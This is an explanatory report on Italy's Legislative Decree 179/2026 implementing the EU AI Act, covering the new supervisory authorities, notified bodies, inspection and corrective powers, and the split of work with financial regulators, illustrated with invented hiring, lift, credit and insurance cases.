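# Italy's Legislative Decree 179/2026 implementing the EU AI Act

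## Background: the EU AI Act, Italy's AI law and the making of the decree

Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026 adapts Italian law to the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The AI Act binds companies and public bodies in Italy directly, and the decree covers what the Act leaves to member states. It gives Italian authorities the power to inspect AI systems, order corrections and impose fines, and it creates a supervised environment where companies can test their systems. It also adds Italian rules on work, training and trade secrets. The decree took effect on 23 October 2026.

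### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. The definition excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The regulation follows the model of EU product law, under which a maker of lifts or medical devices has to show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it, and public authorities check the market afterwards. The strictness of the rules depends more on how a system is used than on its technology. For example, a language model brings heavy duties when it runs a hiring tool, but not when it runs a game.

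The Italian government's explanatory report to its draft decree describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none (Senato della Repubblica, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026).

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits practices that pose an unacceptable risk. These include social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour, the mass collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and, except for medical or safety reasons, software that infers emotions at work or at school.

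High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict conditions on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. The first is that it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act, or a safety component of such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess it. Annex I includes laws on machinery, toys and medical devices. The second is that it serves one of the purposes listed in Annex III under eight numbered fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance both fall under the fifth field, essential services. The decree uses this numbering to divide the work among Italian authorities. A system in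 one of the eight fields is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but this exception never applies to a system that profiles individuals.

Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency rules. People must know that they are talking to a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. All other systems, such as spam filters, count as minimal risk and face no new obligations. General-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, have separate rules and are supervised by the European Commission's AI Office. The Italian draft does not change that office's powers.

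Duties also depend on a person's or organisation's role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. For example, if a software house in Turin built a program that ranks job applicants and sold it under its own brand, it would be the provider. A hospital in Bologna that used the program to shortlist nurses would be the deployer. The provider has the heavier duties, because it must show that the system meets the requirements before selling it. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system's performance and put competent people in charge of oversight. If the hospital resold the program under its own name, or altered it substantially, Article 25 of the AI Act would treat the hospital as a provider too.

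According to the explanatory report in Senato della Repubblica, Article 2 of the draft adopts the AI Act's scope. It covers providers that sell in the EU wherever they are based, deployers in the EU, and providers and deployers outside the EU when the system's output is used in the EU. It also covers importers, distributors, product manufacturers and the authorised representatives of foreign providers.

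### Which duties apply now

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, mainly because the technical standards that companies need to demonstrate compliance were late. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| AI Act duty | Start date | What the Digital Omnibus changed |
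|---|---|---|
| Bans on unacceptable practices | 2 February 2025 | Added a ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) | No new date |
| Transparency about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | No new date |
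| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Extra time until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk systems in the Annex III fields | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in Annex I products | 2 August 2028 | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox per member state | 2 August 2027 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |

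The new dates follow the agreement that negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached in May 2026. The compliance vendor GLACIS (2026) reported the two high-risk dates while that agreement still awaited formal adoption. *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii* (Fabi, 2026), a late-July article for small businesses, also put the high-risk duties in 2027 and the transparency duties in August 2026.

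Because of the postponement, the decree equips the Italian authorities to supervise high-risk systems more than a year before most of the duties on those systems begin. Until December 2027, they can enforce mainly the AI Act's bans and transparency duties against an ordinary company. Italy is moving ahead of the new calendar on the sandbox, however. According to the government's summary of the final text, reproduced by the builders' association ANCE in *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 185 del 4 agosto 2026* (2026), the decree brings forward the start of this test environment.

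### Why a directly applicable regulation still needs national law

An EU directive sets a goal, and each member state writes its own law to reach it. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. A software house in Turin could not defend itself by pointing out that Italy had passed no law on the matter.

The EU has no inspectorate of its own for most AI systems, so the AI Act leaves enforcement to national bodies. Article 70 requires every member state to name at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify AI systems, and at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems once they are on sale or in use. Article 99 sets the maximum fines, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover for the most serious breaches, and leaves the member states to write the rules on penalties within those limits. Article 57 requires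 them to set up a regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment for developing and testing a system under the authorities' supervision. The Governo italiano's *Relazione tecnica* (2026), a costing report on an earlier draft of the decree, starts from the same division, in which the EU sets a uniform framework and the member states have their own tasks.

Under Law 689 of 1981, Italy's general statute on administrative penalties, an authority can fine someone only on the basis of a law that was in force before the breach. A maximum fine in an EU regulation is not enough to meet this requirement, because it leaves undecided which office opens the case, how long the company has to answer, what the fine is for each type of breach and where the company can appeal.

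Italy had done part of this work before the decree. Article 20 of Law 132/2025, its general AI law, had named the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) as the notifying authority and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) as the general market surveillance authority and single contact point for the EU. The same law kept a role for the Bank of Italy, the securities regulator CONSOB and the insurance regulator IVASS in their own sectors. But these bodies lacked a full set of powers under the AI Act. According to the explanatory report in Senato della Repubblica, the decree's first purpose is to give AgID and ACN all the supervisory, inspection and sanctioning powers that the AI Act provides for.

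### Law 132/2025 and the government's mandate

Article 76 of the Italian Constitution allows Parliament to delegate lawmaking on a defined subject to the government, through a law that sets a time limit and the principles the government must respect. The government then writes a legislative decree, which has the same force as an act of Parliament. In an emergency, the government can instead issue a decree-law without prior delegation, but it lapses unless Parliament converts it into law within 60 days. The Constitutional Court can annul provisions of a legislative decree that fall outside the mandate, so the decree's validity depends partly on the wording of the delegating law.

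The government's power to issue the decree comes from Law 132 of 23 September 2025, which the official gazette published two days later (Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025)). The law opens with principles for the research, development and use of AI, with an emphasis on human-centred use, and also sets rules for particular sectors. Cleary Gottlieb's *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025) gives 10 October 2025 as the date it entered into force.

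Article 24(1) gave the government twelve months from that day, until 10 October 2026, to adopt "one or more" legislative decrees adapting national law to the AI Act. It first had to obtain opinions from the competent parliamentary committees, the Garante (Italy's independent data protection authority) and the Unified Conference, which brings together the state, regions, provinces and municipalities.

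The second paragraph lists the criteria. Several concern enforcement. The government had to:

- give the authorities their supervisory, inspection and sanctioning powers;
- make use of secondary rules, which the authorities themselves can issue and update as the technology changes;
- allow the authorities to demand information from providers, to inspect remotely or on site without warning, and to check tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions;
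- bring the Italian system of penalties into line with Article 99 of the AI Act.

Other criteria in the same list deal with training, which is why the decree's official title combines two largely unrelated subjects, "powers of the national authorities" and "the use of artificial intelligence in training".

The government was free to adopt more than one decree, and it put police use of AI and civil and criminal liability into a companion text, Decree 160/2026. These rules apply from 30 September 2026, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

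### From draft to law

The Council of Ministers, Italy's cabinet, provisionally approved both texts on 10 June 2026 (Consiglio dei Ministri, *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026*, 2026). Provisional approval starts the consultation and has no legal effect on anyone outside government.

On 3 July the minister for relations with Parliament, Luca Ciriani, sent the draft to the president of the Senate, where it became Atto del Governo 421. His covering letter asked the committees to treat the matter as urgent even though the opinions of the Unified Conference, the Garante, ACN and AgID were still missing (Senato della Repubblica). Parliament therefore began examining the draft without the formal views of ACN and AgID, the two agencies that were to run the new system.

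The government also hurried the consultation with the regions. The next ordinary meeting of the Unified Conference was due on 23 July, but the prime minister's legal department asked for an extraordinary session in the week before, and for an earlier technical meeting. The regions, the provinces and the association of municipalities sent amendments within days. The Conferenza Unificata's *Parere, ai sensi dell'articolo 24, comma 1, della legge 23 settembre 2025* (2026), dated 20 July, is favourable and includes one request from the regions, for advance notice of any agreement between the AI authorities that affects regional or local administrations. The undersecretary for technological innovation accepted the request at the meeting.

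The Senate's committees received the draft decree on 3 July, and the Garante adopted its opinion, *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (Garante Privacy, 2026), on 14 July. On 29 July the Chamber of Deputies' committees on transport and on productive activities gave a favourable opinion with observations. According to ANCE's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026), their main concern was that the sandbox might become an isolated structure of little use to small firms. They asked for help with interpreting obligations and preparing documents, and for a link with the European Digital Innovation Hubs, publicly funded centres that already advise companies on technology. Such parliamentary opinions do not bind the government, and ANCE, which had argued for similar changes at a hearing a week earlier, pointed out that they would have little practical effect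 unless the government acted on them.

The cabinet gave its final approval on 4 August, six days after the Chamber's opinion; Italpress' *Ok del Cdm al decreto legislativo sull'IA* (2026) reported it the next morning. According to the government's summary in ANCE, the final version differs from the draft in four respects:

- A new article provides for the involvement of the regions and autonomous provinces. The regions had asked only for an extra paragraph in Article 7.
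- The text spells out the Garante's powers over AI used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control.
- A clarification on recruitment separates the search for and selection of candidates from the final decision to hire.
- The text takes account of the Digital Omnibus, which the EU had adopted after the draft left the cabinet in June.

The innovation hubs do not appear among these changes.

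Two more months passed before the decree became law. It is dated 7 October, three days before the mandate expired. Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*, a commentary on the published text, dates its publication in Gazzetta Ufficiale no. 234 to 8 October and its entry into force to 23 October, after the usual fifteen days. Tecnica della Scuola's *Intelligenza Artificiale a scuola* (2026), an article for teachers, gives the same date of entry into force.

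### How the decree is organised

The draft had 51 articles in five chapters. The published decree has 54, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026), a summary of an article in the business daily Il Sole 24 Ore. The new article on the regions is one of the three additions. The outline below is based on the draft, so the numbers of later articles may differ in the published decree.

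Chapter I consists of a single article of definitions. Chapter II, by far the longest, covers the powers of the national authorities in Articles 2 to 34. It sets out scope and principles (Articles 2 and 3), the authorities and how they coordinate (4 to 12), the approval of certification bodies (13), market surveillance (14 to 18), penalties (19 to 25) and the sandbox (26 to 31). Its last three articles amend sector laws and add further provisions. Chapter III covers training, the professions, work, health care and public administration. Chapter IV covers trade secrets, protecting business information and technical experience concerning data, algorithms and mathematical methods. Chapter V contains the financial provisions.

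The draft's numbering is still reliable for the first part of Chapter II. Studio Cataldi places the authorities in Articles 4 to 12 of the published decree and the approval of certification bodies in Article 13, as in the draft, and cites Articles 14 to 17 for market surveillance. The additional articles therefore probably come later.

Two thirds of the draft consists of provisions for applying the AI Act. Most companies will deal with these provisions only when an authority contacts them. Chapters III and IV are shorter, but some of their rules directly affect individuals, such as the rule that a dismissal decided solely by automated processing is void.

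### Is Italy first in Europe?

Italy has twice been described as first in Europe on AI legislation, for different laws. In October 2025 Cleary Gottlieb called it the first member state with a comprehensive framework law on AI, referring to Law 132/2025. In June 2026 the press made a similar claim about the two draft decrees. The headline of Petroni (2026), *Il governo vara i decreti sull'intelligenza artificiale. L'Italia prima in Europa*, put Italy first in Europe without qualification, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Italia steps up efforts on the AI Act* called the country the first member state to adopt a comprehensive framework for the AI Act. At that point Italy had adopted only Law 132/2025. The cabinet had provisionally approved the two drafts, and the decree was more than four months from taking effect.

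Other countries had acted earlier on separate parts of the implementation. Spain, the clearest case for institutions, created a dedicated agency for AI supervision, AESIA, in 2023. In the same year it issued a royal decree for a sandbox based on the AI Act, which was then still a proposal. Villani (2024), in *Il sistema di vigilanza sull'applicazione dell'AI Act*, contrasted the Spanish model with the Dutch choice of the privacy authority and the Austrian choice of the telecommunications regulator. Denmark is the better comparison for legislation. Its parliament passed a law in May 2025 that named the Danish authorities and gave them powers of inspection and enforcement, and the law took effect on 2 August 2025.

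The AI Act required every member state to name its authorities and have rules on penalties in place by 2 August 2025. Denmark met that deadline. Italy named AgID and ACN a little over two months late, when Law 132/2025 came into force, and the decree setting out their full powers and the fines followed more than a year after that.

The claim is more accurate if it refers to breadth. The Danish law is a short set of supplementary provisions, while Italy passed a general statute on AI and then two decrees that combine enforcement of the AI Act with domestic rules on employment, schools, the professions, health care, trade secrets, policing and liability. No earlier package in Spain or Denmark covers that range. The headlines date from June, so they can't show whether any other member state had matched it by October 2026.

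## A company that sells a high-risk AI system

Two invented products illustrate what the decree means for a company that sells AI. The first is the Turin software house's program, which ranks job applicants. The second is a passenger lift from a Bergamo firm, which uses a camera and an AI system to stop the doors from closing on a person. The ranking program is high-risk because it serves an employment purpose listed in Annex III. The lift's AI system is high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law requires an outside body to check.

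The postponed high-risk requirements will apply to the program from December 2027 and to the lift from August 2028. A version already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless the provider significantly changes its design. But the AI Act's bans already apply. If the Turin program inferred candidates' emotions from video interviews, ACN could act against it now, because the Act bans inferring emotions in the workplace and the European Commission's guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace.

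Studio Cataldi's commentary confirms that the articles on AgID and ACN kept their draft numbers. Their finer details are available only in the draft, *Schema di decreto legislativo*, so individual paragraphs may differ in the published decree.

### Which product needs an outside body

The Turin firm may assess its program itself. Article 43 of the AI Act allows this procedure, called internal control, for every Annex III field except biometrics. The firm checks its quality management system and compares the program's technical documentation with the high-risk requirements. It also verifies that its development work and its plans for monitoring the program after sale match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and enters the program in an EU database. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

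No authority approves the program before it goes on sale. ACN may therefore be the first outsider to examine the firm's assessment, possibly after the program has ranked thousands of applicants.

The Bergamo firm needs a notified body, an organisation approved to assess whether products meet the rules. Under the EU's lift directive, this body may examine the design, inspect the finished lift or approve the firm's quality system, depending on the procedure the firm chooses. The AI Act adds its own requirements to this assessment, so the firm does not need a separate AI certificate. If the firm buys the doorway system from a supplier and sells it as part of a lift under its own name, the firm still counts as the provider under Article 25 of the AI Act.

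A factory robot would be a more typical example of a machine, but the Digital Omnibus changed the rules for machinery. Tufarelli and La Porta (2026) list the EU's Machinery Regulation among the three laws it amended. Under the political agreement of May 2026, the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, but the Commission can write equivalent requirements into machinery law. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, already requires a notified body when a safety function depends on machine learning that continues to evolve, so the maker of such a robot would still need an outside assessment. Lifts have their own directive, which the Omnibus did not amend.

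Biometrics is the only Annex III field in which a provider may need a notified body. A company that sells a system for picking out individuals in a crowd may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law. These standards are delayed, and until they are ready the company has to go to a notified body.

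### How AgID approves and removes notified bodies

Under Articles 4 and 13, AgID supervises the bodies that assess AI systems. It does not certify the systems itself, and the AI Act forbids it to offer assessment or consultancy services in competition with the bodies it approves.

An Italian organisation that wants to become a notified body under the AI Act applies to AgID and states which kinds of AI system it intends to assess. It normally attaches a certificate from Accredia, the national accreditation body, which checks the competence of laboratories and certifiers in other industries. An applicant without a certificate must supply its own evidence that it qualifies. *Schema di decreto legislativo* also allows AgID to use Accredia for AgID's own evaluation and monitoring.

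AgID then checks whether the applicant meets the requirements of Article 31 of the AI Act. The organisation must have enough technical staff of its own, carry liability insurance and be independent of the companies whose systems it assesses. It can't have helped to design or market those systems. The AgID officials who decide on the application must be different from those who assessed it.

If AgID is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states (hence the term "notified body"). They have two weeks to object if the file contains an accreditation certificate, and two months if it doesn't. The organisation can start work only if no one objects in that time. If someone does object, the Commission holds consultations and then decides whether the approval is justified.

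Article 13 of the draft also requires AgID to monitor notified bodies continuously, through periodic and extraordinary audits. These audits extend to the bodies' subsidiaries and subcontractors, and the notified bodies pay for them.

When an audit reveals a failing, AgID must hear the body's side before acting. It can then restrict the body's approval to certain kinds of system, suspend it or withdraw it, depending on how serious the failing is. The body has ten days to inform the providers it serves. AgID assesses the effect on existing certificates and orders the body to suspend or withdraw any it should not have issued.

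A provider can therefore lose its certificates because of its assessor's failings, but the AI Act limits this risk. If the assessor's designation is suspended, certificates can remain valid if AgID confirms within a month that the systems pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and sets a timetable for correcting the problem. If the designation is withdrawn, certificates can remain valid for another nine months if the authorities of the provider's country confirm the same and another notified body takes over responsibility.

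When the product is a lift, the ministry for enterprises (MIMIT) is involved as well as AgID. MIMIT approves the bodies that assess lifts, and such a body can also check the AI requirements if the authorities have verified that it meets the AI Act's standards of independence and competence. The draft requires AgID to cooperate with the product-safety authorities but does not describe a procedure for this.

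### Registration of systems for critical infrastructure

Providers of most Annex III systems register them in the EU database. The AI Act makes an exception for the second field, critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Providers register these systems nationally, and Article 14 of the decree makes ACN responsible for this registration. The exception may exist because a public list of the software that protects a country's power grid would help attackers.

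For example, a company that sold a water utility an AI system that shuts down pumps when pressure becomes dangerous would register the system with ACN. The Turin firm would register its system in the EU database. The Bergamo firm would not have to register, because the duty covers Annex III systems and not products such as lifts.

Under the draft, the head of ACN sets the registration procedure by decree, in agreement with AgID. ACN must also exchange information with the national contact point for critical entities, the organisations whose services the state considers essential. Many operators of registered systems will probably be critical entities.

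### How ACN opens and investigates a case

ACN supervises both invented products because it is the general market surveillance authority. Article 5 makes the financial authorities and the Garante responsible only for limited groups of high-risk systems. ACN would still supervise the Turin program if a bank bought it to recruit its own staff, because the financial authorities' powers cover systems that banks and insurers use to provide financial services. In that case, ACN would have to cooperate with the financial authorities.

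Article 16 of *Schema di decreto legislativo* lists four ways for a case to begin:

- a report of a serious incident;
- a complaint, unless it is clearly unfounded;
- a report from another authority;
- ACN's own initiative.

Providers of high-risk systems must themselves report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights. If the Turin firm's program were illegally rejecting older applicants, the firm would have to report this within 15 days of discovering it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. ACN then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

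Most of ACN's investigative powers come from Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, which Article 15 of the draft refers to. ACN can demand documents, enter business premises without warning and obtain samples under a false identity. For example, ACN could pose as an ordinary customer, buy the Turin program and test how it ranks fictitious applicants. The AI Act allows authorities to carry out some of these checks remotely, which helps when the software runs on a server in another city. ACN must also arrange operational cooperation with the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police.

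The AI Act adds powers specific to AI. The provider of a high-risk system must give ACN full access to its documentation and to the data it used for training and testing. ACN can access the source code only if it gives reasons for its request, shows that it needs the code to assess compliance, and has first exhausted the checks it can make with the documentation and data.

If the Turin firm wanted to test its program on real applicants at the hospital in Bologna before selling it, Article 60 of the AI Act would require it to submit a test plan to ACN, wait for approval, obtain the applicants' informed consent and make sure that it could reverse or disregard the program's output. The test could last six months and be extended once by up to another six. The draft allows ACN to check how the firm conducts the test and to inspect it remotely or on site, again without warning. Under Article 76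 of the AI Act, ACN can order changes to the test, suspend it or end it.

How useful these powers are depends on whether ACN has staff who can interpret a training dataset or design a test for discrimination, because a firm that assesses its own product will usually know far more about it than the inspectors do.

### What ACN can order

The draft names ACN as the authority responsible for measures under Articles 79, 80, 82 and 83 of the AI Act. The table shows how these measures would apply to hypothetical problems with the Turin program.

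| AI Act article | Situation | What ACN can order | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | The system poses a risk and breaches the AI Act | Correction, withdrawal from sale or recall, within 15 working days at most | Poor training data leads the program to rank women lower |
| 80 | The provider has wrongly classified the system as not high-risk | Compliance with the high-risk requirements | The firm describes the program as a filing tool, but it profiles applicants |
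| 82 | The system meets the requirements but still poses a risk | Measures that remove the risk | The program passes its checks but disadvantages people with a speech impairment |
| 83 | A formal element is missing, such as the CE marking, the declaration of conformity or the registration | Correction of the defect | The firm has not entered the program in the EU database |

Article 80 is likely to matter for hiring software. A provider decides for itself whether the exception for narrow procedural tasks applies, and no outside body checks the decision before sale. But the exception never covers profiling, and it's hard to rank applicants without evaluating their personal characteristics. The provider must also register any system it exempts this way, so ACN can search the EU database for doubtful cases without waiting for a complaint.

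Under Article 82, ACN can require a provider to change its product even if the provider has followed every rule, because technical requirements cannot anticipate every harm. Before ordering a measure under this article, ACN must consult the public bodies that protect the fundamental rights concerned.

If the Turin firm ignored an order under Article 79, ACN could restrict or ban the program in Italy, or withdraw or recall it. It would then notify the Commission and the other member states. If no one objected within three months, or 30 days in a case about a banned practice, the measure would count as justified under the AI Act and the other member states would have to take appropriate measures too.

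Article 81 is missing from ACN's list because it deals with disputes between countries. If another member state or the Commission objected to ACN's measure, the Commission would decide, normally within six months, whether the measure was justified. If it was not, Italy would have to withdraw it, and the Turin firm could sell its system in Italy again.

ACN can also impose fines, separately from these orders.

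### Joint supervision of the lift

By default, the AI Act leaves the AI in lifts, toys and medical devices to the authorities that already supervise those products. Article 74(3) allows a member state to choose another authority if it ensures coordination with the existing ones. Italy has put ACN in charge of AI in all these products.

A single agency can develop expertise in AI and interpret the requirements in the same way for a lift and a toy, which helps companies that sell to several industries. But ACN has no particular knowledge of lifts. If the doors of the Bergamo lift closed on a passenger, the AI system might have failed to recognise the person, or it might have sent a correct signal to a defective motor. An inspector who looked only at the software could miss a fault in the motor.

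Article 8 of the draft addresses this problem by having ACN and the product-safety authority carry out their checks together when a product falls under both the AI Act and an EU product-safety law. For lifts, that authority is MIMIT, alongside the labour ministry. Legislative Decree 157 of 2022, which organises market surveillance in Italy, divides products among the ministries.

As part of their duty to cooperate, ministry inspectors examining a lift must promptly inform ACN if they have reason to believe that it contains an AI system covered by the AI Act. This rule matters because a lift's AI component does not appear in the EU database. ACN can also work through the other authorities instead of sending its own inspectors. According to the explanatory report in Senato della Repubblica, it can use their local offices, as well as the customs agency and the Guardia di Finanza, which check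 products entering the EU market.

The authorities supervise jointly, but Article 16 of the draft still names ACN alone as competent for the AI Act's corrective measures. Under Article 74(4) of the AI Act, the Act's procedures for these measures do not apply to a product whose own safety law already contains procedures with an equivalent level of protection. The lift directive has its own procedure for dangerous lifts, so the authorities would have to decide whether that procedure also protects people adequately against a failure of the AI system. If it does, an order to the Bergamo firm would follow the lift directive's procedure instead of the AI Act's.

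The draft provides for a technical meeting to settle disagreements about competence. Senato della Repubblica explains that MIMIT, as Italy's liaison office for market surveillance, convenes the authorities concerned, and that the meeting can cover a single case or a whole category of products. The meeting is meant to help the authorities reach a solution, but the explanatory report identifies no one who would decide if they failed to agree. MIMIT would also be an awkward convener for lifts, since it would be a party to the dispute. The draft allows ACN and the ministries to reduce the risk of disputes by agreeing in advance how to divide the work, but doesn't require them to do so.

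### The Coordination Committee

Law 132/2025 created a Coordination Committee at the prime minister's office. Its members are the heads of AgID, ACN and the government's department for digital transformation. The financial authorities take part when it discusses matters within their competence.

The committee deals with general policy. Under Article 12 of *Schema di decreto legislativo*, it can give common guidance on the agreements between authorities and on the guidelines, recommendations and good practices that each authority issues. AgID and ACN must inform it when they open negotiations on an agreement and when they sign one. It also sets the priorities of the regulatory sandbox.

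Article 12 gives the committee no power to hear appeals or decide individual cases, so the Bergamo firm could not ask it to overrule ACN. A conflict between ACN and MIMIT over a lift would go to the technical meeting. The committee could help earlier, by promoting a common model for agreements with the ministries or by preventing AgID and ACN from publishing contradictory guidance. The draft expressly preserves the powers of the Garante and of the communications regulator AGCOM, which supervises online services.

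### What falls to the European Commission's AI Office

The Turin firm would probably not train its own language model and might build its program on a general-purpose model from a large AI company. ACN would then check the hiring program, and the Commission's AI Office would check whether the model's developer met its own duties, such as preparing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as a model helping someone carry out a major cyberattack.

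Article 5 of the draft preserves the AI Office's powers under Articles 75, 88 and 89 of the AI Act. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so neither ACN nor AgID can fine a developer for breaching them. The Commission has had its full enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it.

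When the same company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office supervises both. Two hiring programs with the same function could therefore have different supervisors, one in Rome and one in Brussels, depending on whether the seller also developed the underlying model. The Digital Omnibus strengthened the AI Office's role and kept exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and financial institutions.

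Adapting a model does not usually make a company responsible for the whole model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the Turin firm would become the provider of a general-purpose model if its modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning on job applications would take far less. The firm would still be fully responsible for its hiring program, even if the model caused the fault.

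ACN could find such a fault difficult to investigate, because the Turin firm might not have the relevant information about the model. If ACN cannot complete its investigation because it lacks access to that information, Article 75 lets it ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

### The rules that ACN and AgID still need

The decree leaves much of the procedure to later acts. The table lists those that, under the first 28 articles of the draft, ACN or AgID must issue or ACN must propose.

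| Article of the draft | Act | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Decree of the prime minister, on ACN's proposal and with the economy minister | Calculation of the cost of checks on products that turn out not to comply |
| 13 | AgID's own procedures | Assessment, designation and notification of certification bodies |
| 14 | Decree of ACN's director general, in agreement with AgID | National registration of critical-infrastructure systems |
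| 15 | Regulation issued by the prime minister, on ACN's proposal | Conduct of inspections and adoption of corrective measures |
| 18 | Decree of ACN's director general | Handling of complaints |
| 24 | Separate regulations for AgID and ACN | Procedure and time limits for fines |
| 26 and 28 | Joint decrees of the two directors general | Access to the sandbox, its operation and the group that runs it |

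It is unclear whether any of these acts had been adopted by early December 2026, six weeks after Legislative Decree 179/2026 took effect. The draft sets a deadline only for the decree on costs, 90 days from the legislative decree's entry into force. If the published text has the same deadline, it falls on 21 January 2027.

For the Turin and Bergamo firms, the regulation under Article 15 matters most. The decree already gives ACN the power to inspect them, but this regulation will set out how inspections work and how ACN adopts its orders. The draft sets no date for it. If the government hasn't issued the regulation by December 2027, the delay will affect the supervision of most high-risk systems, but ACN may need the procedure sooner for cases about banned practices.

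## A bank that scores borrowers and an insurer that sets premiums

Financial supervisors check the high-risk AI systems that banks and insurers use in their core business. This is the AI Act's default, which Italy kept for finance but not for lifts, where it put ACN in charge of the AI inside the product. Two invented companies, a bank in Verona and an insurer in Trieste, illustrate how the default works in finance.

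According to Studio Cataldi, the powers of the Bank of Italy, CONSOB and IVASS are in Article 5(b) and Article 17 of the published decree, as in the draft. This section describes those articles, and Article 9 on cooperation, from the draft and its explanatory report, so individual paragraphs may differ in the published decree.

### Why financial supervisors have a role

Under Article 74(6) of the AI Act, the national authority that already oversees a financial institution also supervises its high-risk AI systems. This applies if EU law regulates the institution, the institution sells the system, puts it into service or uses it, and that activity is directly connected with its financial services. Article 74(7) lets a member state choose another authority, so Italy could have given this work to ACN as well.

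The AI Act's recitals justify the default by the need for consistency with financial law, which already requires banks and insurers to manage risks, keep records and control their internal processes. A bank that develops a high-risk system meets most of the Act's requirement for a quality management system by following the banking rules on internal governance, but it must add the Act's own risk management, monitoring after launch and procedures for reporting serious incidents. The Bank of Italy already checks compliance with those governance rules, which ACN would have to learn.

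The European Central Bank directly supervises Italy's largest banks, but Article 74(6) refers only to national authorities. The Bank of Italy would therefore check a large bank's credit-scoring system too. It would have to promptly tell the ECB about any findings that might matter for supervising the bank's financial soundness.

### What points 5(b) and 5(c) cover

Point 5(b) of Annex III covers AI systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or give them a credit score. Point 5(c) covers those used for risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. A low credit score can prevent someone from getting a mortgage, a flat or a phone contract, and a model trained on past lending data can repeat past discrimination. Gabricci (2025), writing about banking, adds that the decision process may be opaque, and argues that these risks add to the traditional ones and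 require rethinking the principles of sound and prudent management.

Both points are fairly narrow, as these invented cases show.

| Use of AI | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Verona bank scores a person who wants a car loan | Yes | Point 5(b) |
| The bank scores a limited company | No | Point 5(b) covers only individuals |
| The bank looks for fraudulent card payments | No | Point 5(b) excludes fraud detection |
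| The Trieste insurer prices a life policy for an individual | Yes | Point 5(c) |
| The insurer prices car insurance | No | Point 5(c) covers only life and health insurance |

The Verona bank also has to check whether its scorer is an AI system. Many lenders use scorecards based on logistic regression, a long-established statistical method. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude some uses of this method from the definition of AI, but it isn't clear how far the exclusion extends to credit scoring.

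The high-risk duties for both companies start in December 2027. From then on, both must also assess how such a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it, and send the results to their supervisor. Most private deployers don't have this duty, which applies mainly to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, but the AI Act extends it to anyone who deploys a system under point 5(b) or 5(c).

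Borrowers already have some protection. PMI.it's *Credit scoring AI, obblighi UE al 2027 e tutele in vigore* (2026), an article for small businesses, contrasts the 2027 start date with the safeguards in force today, including the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender relies heavily on the score. The Garante can already enforce that rule against the Verona bank.

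### How the decree divides the work

Article 5 of the draft divides high-risk systems according to the law that governs the financial service. It doesn't mention points 5(b) and 5(c) of Annex III. The explanatory report in Senato della Repubblica links Article 5 to those points, based on the current version of the annex.

| Authority | Services in connection with which it supervises high-risk AI | Systems now in Annex III |
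|---|---|---|
| Bank of Italy | Loans and other services under the banking law (Legislative Decree 385 of 1993) | Point 5(b), creditworthiness |
| CONSOB | Services under the investment law (Legislative Decree 58 of 1998) | None named |
| IVASS | Insurance, reinsurance and the distribution of insurance products under the insurance code (Legislative Decree 209 of 2005) | Point 5(c), life and health insurance |

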